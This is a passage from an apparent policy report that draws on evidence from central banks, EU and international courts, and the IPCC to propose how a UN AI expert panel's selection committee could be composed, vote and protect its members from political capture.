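Under this definition, forcing out the old governor is enough to make a change political, even if the new one is a respected economist. In India, for example, central bank governors had routinely received two-year extensions, but Raghuram Rajan left in 2016 after weeks of public attacks. The results therefore concern political interference in general and don't isolate the effect of loyal appointees. But after a political change, 30 per cent of new governors were members of a political party when they started, compared with 4 per cent after other changes. They were also less likely to have made their careers in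 central banking (32 against 56 per cent) or to hold a doctorate (34 against 60 per cent).

### What happened after the reforms

Lawmakers hoped that stronger legal protection would make appointments more independent. Legal independence rose sharply after 1997, but the average appointment score in Ioannidou and colleagues' data stayed roughly flat. Bolhuis and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between a country's legal independence and its share of political changes.

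This is good evidence that the laws did not transform appointments, but they may still have helped a little. By Ioannidou and colleagues' estimates, a reform that raised a country's legal independence by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would increase the score of later appointments by about 0.02. Their figures imply a 95 per cent range from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.14.

They also claim that appointments became more political after reforms meant to protect the bank, but their evidence is a narrower comparison. They looked at how the legal rules that protect governors personally, such as those on appointment, length of term and dismissal, were related to governors' independence before and after the bank could set interest rates on its own. Before the bank had that power, stronger protection went with slightly more independent governors, though the difference could easily be chance. Afterwards,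 each additional 0.1 of protection went with a fall of about 0.14 in the independence score.

By these estimates, giving the bank control of interest rates would lower the score by almost half a point where the governor is well protected (0.7 on the scale) and raise it by 0.15 where protection is weak (0.3). A government seems to have more reason to appoint a friend when it cannot easily dismiss them later, as with Ennser-Jedenastik's West European regulators.

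But the size of this effect is less believable than its direction. A fall of half a point on a one-point scale is suspiciously large. The estimate's standard error also ranges from 0.06 to 0.44 across four versions that differ mainly in their control variables, which can happen when a result depends on a few countries. When Ioannidou and colleagues used a statistical method to weight the three tests, instead of counting them equally, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. They also warn that countries tended to pass several reforms together, so nobody can attribute the change to one of them.

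Outside pressure seems to have restrained governments. The negative pattern was weaker in countries negotiating to join the European Union and in those under an IMF lending programme. Governors appointed during an IMF programme scored almost half a point higher than others in the same country, presumably because a government that needs a loan risks more by appointing a friend.

Politicians may also decide how much independence to grant a central bank with a particular governor in mind. *Opportunistic, not Optimal Delegation* (Baerg, Gray and Willisch, 2020) argues that leaders worry about appointing a future rival. The fear is reasonable, since Josef Tošovský, the first governor of the Czech Republic's newly independent central bank, served as prime minister in 1998 and then returned to the bank.

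In the post-communist countries that Baerg and colleagues studied, 40 per cent of central bank governors between 1990 and 2012 had been politicians. That share stayed fairly constant while legal independence rose. Banks led by former politicians generally had less freedom to set policy, but the gap narrowed when the country's leader faced a close election. Baerg and colleagues argue that a leader at risk of losing has better uses for time and money than working out which candidates have political ambitions. If they are right, the same political bargain can produce both the law and the appointment, so a correlation between the two does not show that the law changed the appointment.

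### Which governors keep their jobs

Appointment is only one of the ways a government can influence a central bank. *Party politics and the survival of central bank governors* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2014) covers 195 governors in 30 European democracies from 1945 to 2012. Governors with ties to the party in power faced a 50 per cent lower risk of removal than other governors, after adjustments for age, term limits, the economy and the bank's legal independence. Ties to the opposition raised the risk only in a governor's first four years. Politicians may rely on party ties to predict how a new governor will behave, and rely on them less once the governor has a record.

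Right-wing governments appointed their own side more consistently than left-wing ones did. Half of the right-wing governments' appointees came from right-wing parties, according to Ennser-Jedenastik's summary of the study. Left-wing governments chose left-wing governors 30 per cent of the time and right-wing governors 23 per cent. They may have chosen right-wing governors to reassure investors, or because conservatives outnumbered the left among qualified candidates. The second explanation would be a case of mirroring, as in American judicial selection.

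Ioannidou and colleagues seemed to find the opposite about survival. In their data, a governor who scored one standard deviation higher for independence (0.37 points) was about 32 per cent less likely to leave early. But the two studies measured ties at different times. Ennser-Jedenastik looked at governors' ties to whichever party was in power each year, while Ioannidou and colleagues recorded ties on the day of appointment. A party loyalist is safe until the party loses an election and may then be the first to be replaced, while a governor without a party can work with either side. The samples also differ, since many of the 57 countries have less stable politics than the 30 European democracies.

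Bolhuis and colleagues report that governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. The gap is less informative than it seems, because early removal was one of their reasons for calling a change political.

Legal protection may do more against dismissal than against biased appointments, which fits the results for regulators in Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control*. A court can check whether a government had lawful grounds to dismiss someone, but it is much harder to show that a qualified person got a job for the wrong reason.

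### Do political appointees run the bank differently?

Political appointments matter more if the appointees behave differently from other governors. The experts whom Ioannidou and colleagues surveyed thought that governors who looked independent when appointed had usually acted independently in office. This held even when the score for independence at appointment left out the experts' own opinions of the appointment. The table gives the main results on the economy.

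| Outcome | Comparison | Difference | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation during the governor's term (Ioannidou and colleagues) | Score one standard deviation higher | About 24% lower | Correlation |
| Chance of a government debt crisis during the term (Ioannidou and colleagues) | Score one standard deviation higher | 4.1 percentage points lower | Correlation |
| Return on two-year government bonds in the 11 days around the announcement (Ioannidou and colleagues) | Score one standard deviation higher | 0.12% higher | Market reaction, closer to causal |
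| Rise in interest rates that forecasters expect for each extra point of expected inflation (Bolhuis and colleagues) | Governor after a political change against other governors | About 0.5 points against 0.73 | Correlation |
| Long-term inflation expectations two years later (Bolhuis and colleagues) | Countries with a political change against a weighted mix of similar countries | 0.2 percentage points higher | Causal if the comparison countries are a good match |

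The results for whole terms in office are correlations, so the governor might not be the cause of the inflation. A government short of money might both appoint an ally and cause inflation by overspending. Ioannidou and colleagues accept this explanation as plausible. They still found a link after controlling for the inflation each governor inherited, but this control doesn't rule out that a government appointed an ally because it expected trouble later.

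Bond prices are better evidence because they can react to an appointment before the governor has done anything. Ioannidou and colleagues used only cases in which the previous governor had completed a full term, to avoid measuring the effects of a crisis instead of an appointment. Investors preferred the more independent appointees, but the effect is small and currencies did not react clearly. Investors may also have been responding to competence, which is hard to separate completely from independence.

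Bolhuis and colleagues tried to identify the effects of political changes of governor using monthly data from 26 countries. They compared countries where such a change had just been announced with countries that had no change of governor, allowing for earlier trends in inflation, growth and interest rates. Short-term interest rates fell after political changes, while inflation and economic growth rose. Nothing similar happened after routine changes. Forecasts of government borrowing hardly moved, so extra public spending is unlikely to explain the faster growth. However, the uncertainty ranges are wide, and a government might time a dismissal to suit an economic shift that only it foresees.

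These results suggest that political interference gets politicians some of what they want, at least for a while. Credit becomes cheaper and growth speeds up within a year or two, but Bolhuis and colleagues found no increase in forecasts of long-term growth.

The damage was worse when the new governor had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. After political changes that brought in such a governor, long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point compared with similar countries. They hardly changed when the new governor was orthodox. However, Bolhuis and colleagues judged orthodoxy from news coverage of a governor's entire term, with the help of a language model. They may therefore have labeled some governors unorthodox because those governors let inflation rise, which would exaggerate the difference.

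A clear inflation target seems to make the choice of governor less important. Ioannidou and colleagues found that the link between a governor's independence and inflation nearly disappeared at banks with an explicit target. Anyone can check the latest inflation figures to see whether the governor has missed it. An AI risk assessment body has no equivalent target, so its members' judgement is harder to check and the choice of members probably matters more.

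### Direct and indirect appointment in the United States

None of these cross-country studies separates governors chosen through a committee from those a president or minister picked directly. The studies are fairly good evidence that politicians turn to appointments when they lose other ways to influence a central bank, but they do not show whether a selection committee would have prevented this.

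The US Federal Reserve allows a more direct comparison because it uses both methods. The president nominates the seven members of its Board of Governors, and the Senate confirms them. Local directors choose the presidents of the twelve Reserve Banks, subject to the Board's approval. In the shortlist model, this is equivalent to submitting a list of one name. All seven governors and five of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents vote on interest rates at any one time, so the governors have a majority if every seat is filled.

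Chappell, Havrilesky and McGregor (1993), in *Partisan Monetary Policies*, used these votes to estimate how individual members responded to economic conditions. They concluded that differences in monetary policy between Democratic and Republican administrations came mainly from whom presidents appointed to the Board, and less from pressure on sitting members. This fits the international evidence that appointments are the main route for political influence, though the study's data are now decades old.

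Reserve Bank presidents who dissent have usually wanted higher interest rates than the majority, while dissenting governors have more often wanted lower ones. Politicians tend to prefer low rates, so one explanation is that indirect appointment shields Reserve Bank presidents from the White House. Another is selector skew, with bankers' preferences taking the place of the U.S. president's. Commercial banks elect most of each Reserve Bank's directors, and lenders have their own reasons to dislike inflation.

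The two groups also have different careers. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Chappell, Havrilesky and McGregor that found that members who had worked for the Federal Reserve or elsewhere in government tended to favour easier policy. They also cite later research showing that members' personal experiences of inflation affected their forecasts and votes. Researchers would need to compare people with similar backgrounds who reached the committee by different routes to isolate the effect of the appointment method. Even then, the most political candidates might seek one kind of post and avoid the other.

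### Sweden's General Council

Sweden comes closer to having a real selection committee. Its parliament elects the General Council of the Riksbank, the central bank, and the council appoints the Executive Board, which sets interest rates. The committee in the UN's May 2025 draft would also have made appointments itself.

Because parliament elects the council, parties still help choose the bank's leaders. But several parties usually share the council's seats, so no single minister can appoint a friend. This should work best when power in parliament is divided, since a party with a large majority could fill the council itself and get much the same result as a president who appoints directly.

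There is little evidence on whether the council makes a difference. Sweden is one of Ennser-Jedenastik's 30 countries, but the results pool them all. The Riksbank's record would not settle the question either, because Sweden also has an inflation target, strong courts and a tradition of independent public agencies. If Sweden or a similar country changed only how it appoints its central bankers, the effect would be more informative than comparisons with countries that have weaker institutions.

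### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In August 2025, Donald Trump became the first president in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history to try to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook. Governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". The case tests this combination of protections, which America's vaccine advisers lacked when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed them all.

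The director of a federal housing agency had accused Cook of mortgage fraud, and Trump cited this when he announced her dismissal a few days later. Cook denies the allegation. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, reports Cook's view that the case was really about her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates. Her term runs until 2038, so Trump could not wait for the seat to become free.

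A federal court blocked the removal within weeks, far sooner than in the vaccine case, and Cook stayed in office. In June 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave the lower court's order in place while the case continues. The majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) rests on the narrow point that the law entitled Cook to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before the president decided.

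The justices also rejected the government's argument that courts cannot review a president's reasons for removing a governor. They said the law sets a substantial threshold for "cause", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise, any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and governors would consider that risk when they voted. This is a good argument for protecting the members of any independent body, because the threat of dismissal may be enough to influence their decisions.

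The protection still has gaps. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the majority did not fully define "cause", so Trump could follow the correct procedure and try again. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court let presidents dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* explains that this ruling held similar protections elsewhere to be unconstitutional. The Federal Reserve kept its protection largely because of its history, going back to the first national banks. An American agency regulating AI would probably not qualify for the same protection.

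Cook's case also fits a pattern in other democracies. *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, studies parties that exist mainly to advance their leader's career and whose members seldom object to what the leader does. It counts Trump's Republican Party among them. Governments were reported to be pressing for lower interest rates in about 4 per cent of the quarters studied between 2010 and 2018. The estimated probability of such a report rose from 1 per cent under the least leader-centred parties to 4 per cent under the most, leaving out the extreme tenth at each end. These are correlations, but each party's measure uses only information from before its leader took office, so a later dispute with the central bank cannot have influenced it.

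Frantz and colleagues also found that leaders of such parties were more likely to weaken the bank's legal independence, but mainly where courts and legislatures did little to restrain them. They found no clear effect where those restraints were strong. Cook kept her job because a court enforced the law, which suggests that rules on dismissal may give central bankers very little protection where courts defer to the government.

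Cook's seat also mattered for the Reserve Bank presidents, because the Board of Governors must approve any new term they serve. Their five-year terms all end together, most recently in February 2026. If Trump had gained a majority of allies on the Board before then, those allies could have refused new terms to presidents who opposed lower interest rates, giving Trump influence over posts the White House cannot fill. In December 2025 the Board approved new terms for eleven of the twelve presidents, and the other, Raphael Bostic of Atlanta, was retiring.

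The reappointments might have gone the same way with someone else in Cook's seat. But the episode shows that indirect appointment, in which a Reserve Bank's directors choose its president, offers little protection if the White House controls the Board that must approve their choice. Staggering the presidents' terms would help, because a hostile majority on the Board could then reject only a few presidents each year.

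## Choosing judges and scientists for international bodies

Many governments share the power to appoint members of an international court or scientific panel, so no single president or minister can choose them all. But each government can still try to control its own country's seat. Selection committees for international courts therefore spend most of their time checking governments' nominees. The European Union's committee is one of the best documented.

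### The Article 255 panel

The EU has two main courts. The higher one, the Court of Justice, has one judge from each of the 27 member states, and the General Court has two from each. The Court of Justice also has eleven advocates-general, who advise it on cases. All the judges and advocates-general serve six-year terms that governments can renew.

Until 2010 each EU government proposed one candidate for judge and the others accepted the choice. Rosas (2025), in *Looking ahead*, recalls being surprised, when he became a judge this way in 2001, that nobody at EU level examined candidates. Bradley (2025), in *Conclusions*, knows of no case in which one government objected to another's candidate. Governments had good reason not to object, because one that did could expect trouble over its own next candidate.

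The Treaty of Lisbon created a panel, usually called the Article 255 panel, to examine candidates for the Court of Justice and the General Court. Its seven members are former members of the two courts, judges from national supreme courts and other eminent lawyers. The Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, appoints them for four years on the initiative of the president of the Court of Justice. The European Parliament proposes one of the seven, and in November 2025 it chose Maria Berger by 441 votes to 170, according to its *Appointment of Maria Berger to the panel set up under Article 255* (2025). The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2644* (2025) appointed her and six others from March 2026, with Vassilios Skouris, a former president of the Court of Justice, in charge. Governments choose the people who check their candidates, but the Court of Justice strongly influences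 the choice.

The Article 255 panel considers candidates' legal ability, professional experience, ability to do a judge's work, language skills, ability to work in an international team, and independence and integrity. According to its *Seventh Activity Report* (2022), the panel normally expects at least 20 years of high-level experience for the Court of Justice and 12 to 15 for the General Court, although exceptional ability can make up for less experience. First-time candidates submit publications and accounts of difficult cases they have handled, then answer questions at a private hearing that lasts most of an hour. Judges seeking another term usually have no hearing.

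The panel gives all 27 governments a favourable or unfavourable opinion on a single candidate. It does not compare candidates or write a shortlist. The governments then make the appointment "by common accord", so all of them must agree. Between 2010 and February 2026, the panel judged 36 of 163 first-time candidates (22 per cent) unsuitable, according to the Article 255 panel's *Committee 255 Work*. It approved all 150 candidates seeking renewal.

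### Why governments follow advice they could ignore

Governments have the final say, but as of February 2022 they had followed every opinion. In November 2025 Rosas, then the panel's president, said that governments had always withdrawn candidates who got unfavourable opinions and proposed someone else.

In 2024 Portugal nominated Gonçalo Almeida Ribeiro, the vice-president of its Constitutional Court, for the Court of Justice, and the panel gave an unfavourable opinion. On 25 September Portugal asked the other governments to consider him anyway, according to a list of documents in the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2025). *Adoption of decisions of the Representatives of the Governments* (2024), which the Secretariat of the IGC prepared for a meeting of the governments on 2 October, still included the appointment among the decisions they could take.

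They did not make the appointment. Paulo Rangel, Portugal's foreign minister, later told a parliamentary committee that the panel had been badly divided and had relied on its 20-year guideline, which is not in the treaty. The news agency Lusa reported his claim that 25 governments had agreed with Portugal. He said the other governments still proposed to respect the opinion, to avoid setting a precedent, and to call in the panel's president to discuss the guideline. Portugal proposed a second candidate in December.

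Rangel's account is hard to check because the opinion is secret, and he was defending a defeat. If it is roughly right, governments followed advice they disagreed with because they wanted the panel to keep its authority. An Australian minister acting alone could ignore a selection panel, but Portugal needed the consent of 26 other governments. Any of them could refuse and blame the panel, which is easier than criticising another country's candidate.

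This may also explain why secrecy has done less damage here than in Australia. The Council refuses to publish the opinions because it says publishing them would harm candidates' reputations and make the panel less frank, and the European Ombudsman has accepted this. But each opinion goes to 26 other governments that can block the appointment.

The panel has much less influence over which suitable person a government proposes. In Lithuania, a group of mainly independent experts ranked Virgilijus Valančius, a sitting judge of the General Court, first among the candidates for his own seat. The government instead proposed the second-ranked candidate, whom the panel found unsuitable, and then the third, whom the panel approved. The Court of Justice ruled that a government need not propose the best candidate as long as its choice meets the treaty's requirements, according to Agence Europe's *Appointment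 of EU judges*. The panel can therefore keep out a weak candidate, but it cannot stop a government from choosing among suitable candidates on the basis of loyalty.

Governments also control renewals, because the panel considers a sitting judge only if the government renominates them. In one case a government declined to renominate a judge who had served about five months. The panel told the other governments that it had serious concerns, but did not think it could refuse to consider the replacement candidate. That candidate then withdrew.

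Some critics have the opposite worry, that the panel favours a small circle of EU law specialists, which would be selector skew. Rosas replies that most of the panel's members have always been current or former national judges, and that people from very different backgrounds sit on both courts. This is a fair answer to the claim that former EU judges dominate the panel, but a weaker answer to the worry about skew, because national supreme court judges may also prefer people with careers like their own.

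### Speed and quality at the General Court

A panel that decides whether people keep their jobs may also change how they work. *How do merit commissions affect judicial behavior?* (Cheruvu, Fjelstul and colleagues) models a judge who wants another term and a panel that sees only how much effort the judge puts into meeting its criteria, not how competent the judge is. Effort is less burdensome for competent judges. Refusing a judge has a downside for the panel too, because it embarrasses the government that made the appointment.

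Suppose competence is spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the panel wants at least 7. If the panel loses one point by refusing a judge, it will accept a group of judges who average at least 6. It cannot approve everyone, because all the judges average 5.5. But the judges from 2 to 10 average 6, so the panel demands just enough effort that anyone below 2 would rather give up the job. If the panel loses two points by refusing, it will accept an average of 5, so it approves everyone and no judge has to work harder to impress it.

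Cheruvu and colleagues argue that refusing a judge does the panel more harm if it approved that judge before, because it would be admitting a mistake. Judges appointed before 2010, whom the panel had never approved, would therefore have the most need to impress it. The panel looks at how long judges take to decide cases, so the model predicts that these judges would work faster and write worse judgments.

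They tested this on judgments from 2000 to 2019. They treated longer judgments with more citations as better, and adjusted for the complexity of each case. The table gives their results for the General Court.

| Outcome | Average | Judges already in office, after the panel began | Judges the panel had approved, compared with those it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken over a case | 811 days | 159 days shorter | 206 days longer |
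| Length of judgment | 10,192 words | 3,096 words shorter | 953 words longer |
| Citations of earlier cases | 17 | 7 fewer | 3 more |

There was almost no change at the Court of Justice. Cheruvu and colleagues expected this because they assumed its judges are generally more able, so the panel has less reason to make them prove themselves. The panel's figures support that assumption. By February 2022 it had rejected about a quarter of first-time candidates for the General Court but only about one in seven for the Court of Justice, even though it applies a higher standard there.

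The panel's role in causing the differences in the table is less certain than the differences themselves. A shorter judgment may be clearer. New judges may be slow because they are inexperienced, whoever approved them. All the older judges came under the panel on the same day, so another change at the General Court around 2010 could have made them faster, although Cheruvu and colleagues allow for general differences between years. The panel began comparing judges' speed with the courts' internal deadlines only in 2021, after the data end. Before that, it examined lists of each judge's cases with their dates, which was a vaguer threat, and it had never refused a renewal.

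The risk is plausible for any body whose members want to be reappointed. A committee that judged scientists by how many reports they finished would probably get more reports, but less careful ones.

### Advice that governments sometimes ignore

The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states. According to the Council's parliamentary assembly, each state nominates three candidates for its seat with the help of an advisory panel of experts. The assembly then elects one of them.

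This reverses the usual roles in the shortlist model, so here the government can pad the list. The assembly can protect itself by rejecting the whole list. One of its committees interviews the candidates. According to a count that Bradley cites, between January 2017 and November 2023 the committee proposed rejecting six lists because of those interviews. In 2025 it recommended rejecting Hungary's list on procedural grounds, according to the Council of Europe. The advisory panel also checks that all three candidates are fit for the job, which makes it harder to pad the list with weak ones.

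Its advice carries less weight than the Article 255 panel's. Bradley reports that speakers at a November 2025 seminar said governments and the assembly's committee had "once in a while" not followed it. This is a rough impression and doesn't show how often the advice made a difference. Speakers largely blamed the panel's reliance on written files. When experts who have never met a candidate object, a government may see little reason to drop someone who did well in a national interview. Bradley is more worried about the committee ignoring the advice, because governments may then ask why they should follow it.

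Bradley wants the advisory panel to interview candidates and the committee to choose among those who are good enough. Interviews would probably improve the panel's advice but might not make anyone follow it. To get its candidate appointed, a government at Strasbourg needs a majority in an assembly, while one in the EU needs every other government to agree. That difference could explain more than interviews do about whether the advice is followed, and no reform has yet tested the two separately.

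The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, also has an advisory committee. Its nine members interview candidates and publish their assessments, and the court's member states then elect the judges by secret ballot. Governments often trade votes in such elections, offering to support another country's candidate in return for support in a different election. Because the ballot is secret, a government does not have to explain why it voted for someone the committee rated poorly.

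Even if everyone followed a selection committee's advice, governments could still choose judges whose views they like. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* (2007), the political scientist Erik Voeten used disagreements among judges on the European Court of Human Rights to estimate how ready each was to rule against governments. Governments that favoured European integration or hoped to join the EU tended to send judges who were readier to do so. Both kinds of judge could be fully qualified, so a check on competence would have excluded neither.

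Choosing a judge for their legal philosophy is different from choosing one for their loyalty. In a second study, published in 2008, Voeten found no sign that judges at the European Court of Human Rights voted along geopolitical lines. He did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own government when it was a party to the case. At the time, judges served renewable six-year terms. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term, so they no longer have to please their government to be reappointed, but they may still need a job afterwards.

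### Climate scientists and the summary governments edit

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) resembles an AI assessment body more than any court does, because it reviews research and makes no rules. Governments and observer organisations, such as universities and scientific societies, nominate its authors. Its Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among the nominees. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) lists the Bureau's criteria as expertise and a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines.

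In August 2025, the IPCC's Bureau announced the 664 experts it had picked for the current, seventh round of reports. They came from 111 countries and made up about 18 per cent of the almost 3,800 nominees.

The American government stopped taking part in the IPCC's work early that year, while nominations were open, and announced in January 2026 that it would leave. A group of American universities with observer status, working with the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, nominated nearly 300 scientists instead. A government that controlled all nominations could have kept its country's scientists out by nominating no one. Rich countries' governments can still limit participation when observers make nominations, because they usually pay their authors' travel costs and can forbid their own employees to take part.

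The Bureau is a selection committee that governments elect, so they can try to influence it. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, replaced. The following year the American government backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who defeated Watson. The lobbying may have contributed to Watson's defeat, but many developing countries had their own reasons to want the first chair from a developing country. Under Pachauri, the IPCC's next major report, in 2007, was firmer about human responsibility for warming, and the IPCC shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

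Governments can influence the reports more directly once the authors have finished. Each long report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which most officials and journalists read instead. Delegates from the member governments meet to review the summary and must agree on every sentence. The authors attend and can object to wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, but they cannot force governments to keep a sentence.

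At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed a summary's figures on how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. The groupings could have affected arguments over which countries should cut emissions most. Robert Stavins, an American economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had also removed most of the summary's text on that subject. Many delegates were also negotiating a climate treaty and did not want the summary to weaken their positions.

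A better method of choosing authors would not have prevented this, since nobody objected to the choice of authors. The damage was limited because the income figures stayed in the longer report, where anyone could compare them with the summary. Some delegates also reasonably objected on scientific grounds that sorting countries by income is only one of several ways to present the data.

Line-by-line approval makes the summary harder for governments to dismiss later, because they have agreed to every sentence. Bommasani attributes much of the IPCC's credibility to governments' close involvement. Line-by-line approval may also make the choice of authors less contentious, because governments that can remove unwelcome sentences have less reason to keep out scientists who might write them. If so, bodies whose findings governments cannot edit, such as the UN Panel, should expect more pressure over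 membership.

### What changes when many states appoint

| Body | Who proposes candidates | Who checks or selects them | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU courts | Each government, one name per seat | Article 255 panel, with interviews for new candidates | All 27 governments, which must agree |
| European Court of Human Rights | Each government, three names per seat | Advisory panel, from written files, then a parliamentary committee, with interviews | Parliamentary assembly |
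| International Criminal Court | Member governments | Advisory committee, with interviews | Member governments, by secret ballot |
| IPCC authors | Governments and observer organisations | Bureau elected by governments | The Bureau |

A government that wanted to capture one of these bodies would have to win over many other governments. When Poland's governing party took over the national judicial council, it gained influence over thousands of appointments. It could have proposed only three of the 81 judges on the EU's two courts, and the Article 255 panel would have examined any new candidates. Sharing the power of appointment among governments offers less protection when they want the same thing. Most would probably prefer a human rights court that seldom ruled against governments, and the others involved in appointments would have little reason to object.

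Nationality matters far more in appointments to international bodies than to national ones. If each country has its own seat, candidates compete only with their compatriots, and the best person from one country may be weaker than the fifth best from another. Reserved seats also make it difficult to plan the membership as a whole. Bradley points out that the Article 255 panel cannot influence the overall composition of the EU courts, because it considers one candidate at a time. The IPCC's Bureau can influence which authors are chosen overall, because it selects hundreds together and no country has a reserved place. But it has to weigh regional balance against expertise, and a government that thinks its region has too few authors can raise that complaint at the next Bureau election.

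States can also leave an international body, whereas a minister who dislikes a national court has to accept it or change the law. Burundi and the Philippines withdrew from the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor began to examine alleged crimes in those countries. The possibility of withdrawal gives an international selection committee a reason to be careful about how often it refuses governments' candidates. Portugal accepted its defeat and stayed, and by Rangel's account the other governments made the defeat easier to accept by agreeing to question the panel's president.

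A government also loses influence by leaving. By quitting the IPCC, the American government gives up its vote in Bureau elections and its chance to argue over the summary, while American scientists nominated by their universities can still write the chapters. Similarly, it voted against the UN Panel's experts, but two Americans joined the Panel anyway.

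## What the evidence implies for staffing an international AI panel

Under the UN's May 2025 draft, governments would have elected half of a twenty-member selection committee and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. CADE's summary of the draft doesn't include a voting rule, although control over the choice of experts would have depended largely on that rule.

The table shows one way to rebuild that committee, using evidence from courts, central banks and other expert bodies. Nobody seems to have tried this combination, and several of the rules are supported by little more than arithmetic.

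| Choice | Reworked rule | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the 20 selectors | Governments, the Secretary-General, scientific academies and a lottery, five each | Weak |
| Votes needed to choose an expert | 14, with a draw if nobody gets 14 | Clear arithmetic, little evidence on results |
| List sent to the General Assembly | 40 names and 4 reserves, binding | Fair for binding lists, mostly theory for length |
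| The Assembly's vote | On individuals, with at most 4 refusals | Weak |
| Reasons for each choice | Published | Mixed |
| Experts' terms | One term of four years, with ten ending each year | Fair for single terms, weak for staggering |
| Removal | Only for serious misconduct, after a hearing | Fairly strong where courts can enforce it |
| Declarations of interest | Published for experts and selectors | Weak on results |

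### How many votes it should take

If the committee decides by simple majority, the ten selectors elected by governments can block any candidate by voting together, because the Secretary-General's ten selectors are one vote short of the eleven needed. To appoint a candidate of their own, the government-elected selectors need to win over only one of the other ten.

| Rule | Votes to appoint | Votes to block | Votes a united half needs from the other half |
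|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 6 | 5 |

A two-thirds rule makes it harder for governments to get a loyalist onto the panel, since they would need four votes from the other half of the selectors. But it also makes it easier to keep a critic off, because any seven selectors can block a candidate. Blocking one critic may do little harm, since with about 65 applicants for each seat, someone with similar views could be chosen instead, but seven selectors who blocked every critic of powerful governments would do far more damage.

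High thresholds for appointment could leave seats empty, which would suit a government that dislikes the panel. In Israel, justices and politicians could each block Supreme Court candidates, and the courts had vacancies while the two groups quarrelled over appointments. A panel with a high threshold therefore needs a way to break deadlocks.

The obvious ways to break a deadlock have drawbacks. If the chair has a casting vote, whichever half the chair comes from controls a committee split ten to ten. If the threshold falls to eleven after two months, a group that already has eleven votes will wait the two months. The current experts could stay until the committee agrees on their successors, but then any member who likes the current experts has a reason not to agree.

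Drawing lots is probably the least bad way to fill a seat when no candidate gets fourteen votes. Each selector could name one candidate, and the committee would draw between the two with the most support. Any seven selectors who agree can get their candidate into the draw, because the other thirteen cannot give two rivals seven votes each. A group that blocks a candidate therefore has an even chance of getting someone it likes less, so both sides have a reason to compromise if they dislike risk. A side that doesn't mind the risk might nominate an extreme candidate, so the committee should allow only people it has already judged competent into the draw.

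### Who should choose the selectors

Governments would probably favour selectors who share their views, as the ally principle predicts. The method of electing selectors would have mattered a great deal under the May draft, because the Group of 77 and China has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If every government could vote for ten candidates, that group could fill all ten seats whenever it agreed on names. Letting each of the UN's five regional groups choose its own selectors would prevent this, though the largest countries in each region might then dominate. Selectors from governments would probably also favour experts in public service and, if developing countries had most of the seats, experts on development. Favouring development experts might be useful because the AI field is concentrated in a few rich countries.

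The Secretary-General is less exposed to any one region but depends on the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto a candidate for the job. A Secretary-General who hopes for a second term has a reason to choose selectors whom all five can tolerate. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of António Guterres's successor critical for AI governance. That choice would matter even more if the Secretary-General appointed half the selection committee.

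Scientific academies know more about research than diplomats do. Many belong to the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network that already appoints its own study panels. Academies would probably favour senior scientists with long publication records over younger researchers and people who test AI systems outside universities. Some academies also depend on their governments for money.

Academies may not be very strict about conflicts of interest. Under the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, the academy that nominates a candidate does much of the checking, because it knows the person best. It gets a checklist of four questions but does not have to send back the answers. Candidates sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts, but the statement does not cover bias, which the partnership considers too subjective to judge. This is reasonable for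 a network with few staff, but the academy doing the checking also wants its nominee to succeed.

A lottery among qualified people favours no candidate, and nobody can lobby the winners before the draw. But it reproduces the leanings of the pool, much as American nominating commissions seem to mirror the legal profession. A small draw can also be unbalanced by chance. If 30 per cent of the pool has worked for big AI companies, there is about a 16 per cent chance that at least three of five people drawn will have done so. The organisers could reduce this risk by dividing the pool into groups and drawing from each. They would still have to decide who counts as qualified, and a government that controlled that decision could influence who joins the panel without controlling the draw.

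The main argument for combining these methods is that each has a different weakness. If each fills five seats, no single source can block a candidate under the two-thirds rule, because blocking takes seven votes. Appointing someone takes fourteen, so a candidate needs support from at least three of the four sources. In the original design, governments' ten selectors could have blocked anyone under either rule.

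There is little direct evidence that a mixed committee would choose better experts. Slovakia and Poland show what can happen when one group gains control, but Goelzhauser's study of American state supreme courts found that the make-up of a commission had no consistent effect on how qualified its appointees were. Selectors from different sources could also trade votes so that each group gets some of its favourites, which might produce a less coherent panel than one careful person would choose.

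### From 2,600 applications to forty names

If two selectors read each of 2,600 applications, every selector would have 260 to read, which would take about 43 hours at ten minutes each, before any interviews. UN staff would probably make the first cut, as they did in 2025, and would then have much of the committee's power. Selectors could check for bias by reading a random sample of the applications that staff rejected, including some from every region and discipline.

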